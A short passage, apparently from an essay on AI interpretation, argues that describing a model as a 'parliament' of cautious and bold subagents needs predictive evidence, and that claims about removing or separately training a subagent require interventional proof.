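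This use of the word is reasonable, but it still requires evidence. The description has to predict new behaviour better than a single utility with format effects does, and interpretationists also want to avoid dividing a system more finely than necessary. A "parliament" of subagents that only summarises pairwise choices wouldn't meet that standard.

The two uses also support different conclusions. A researcher who says that a model behaves as if it had a cautious and a bold subagent can use that description to predict its choices. Someone who proposes to remove the bold subagent, or to train it separately, assumes that it exists as a separate part of the model, and showing that requires an intervention. Writing "as if" in the first case avoids making this stronger claim.
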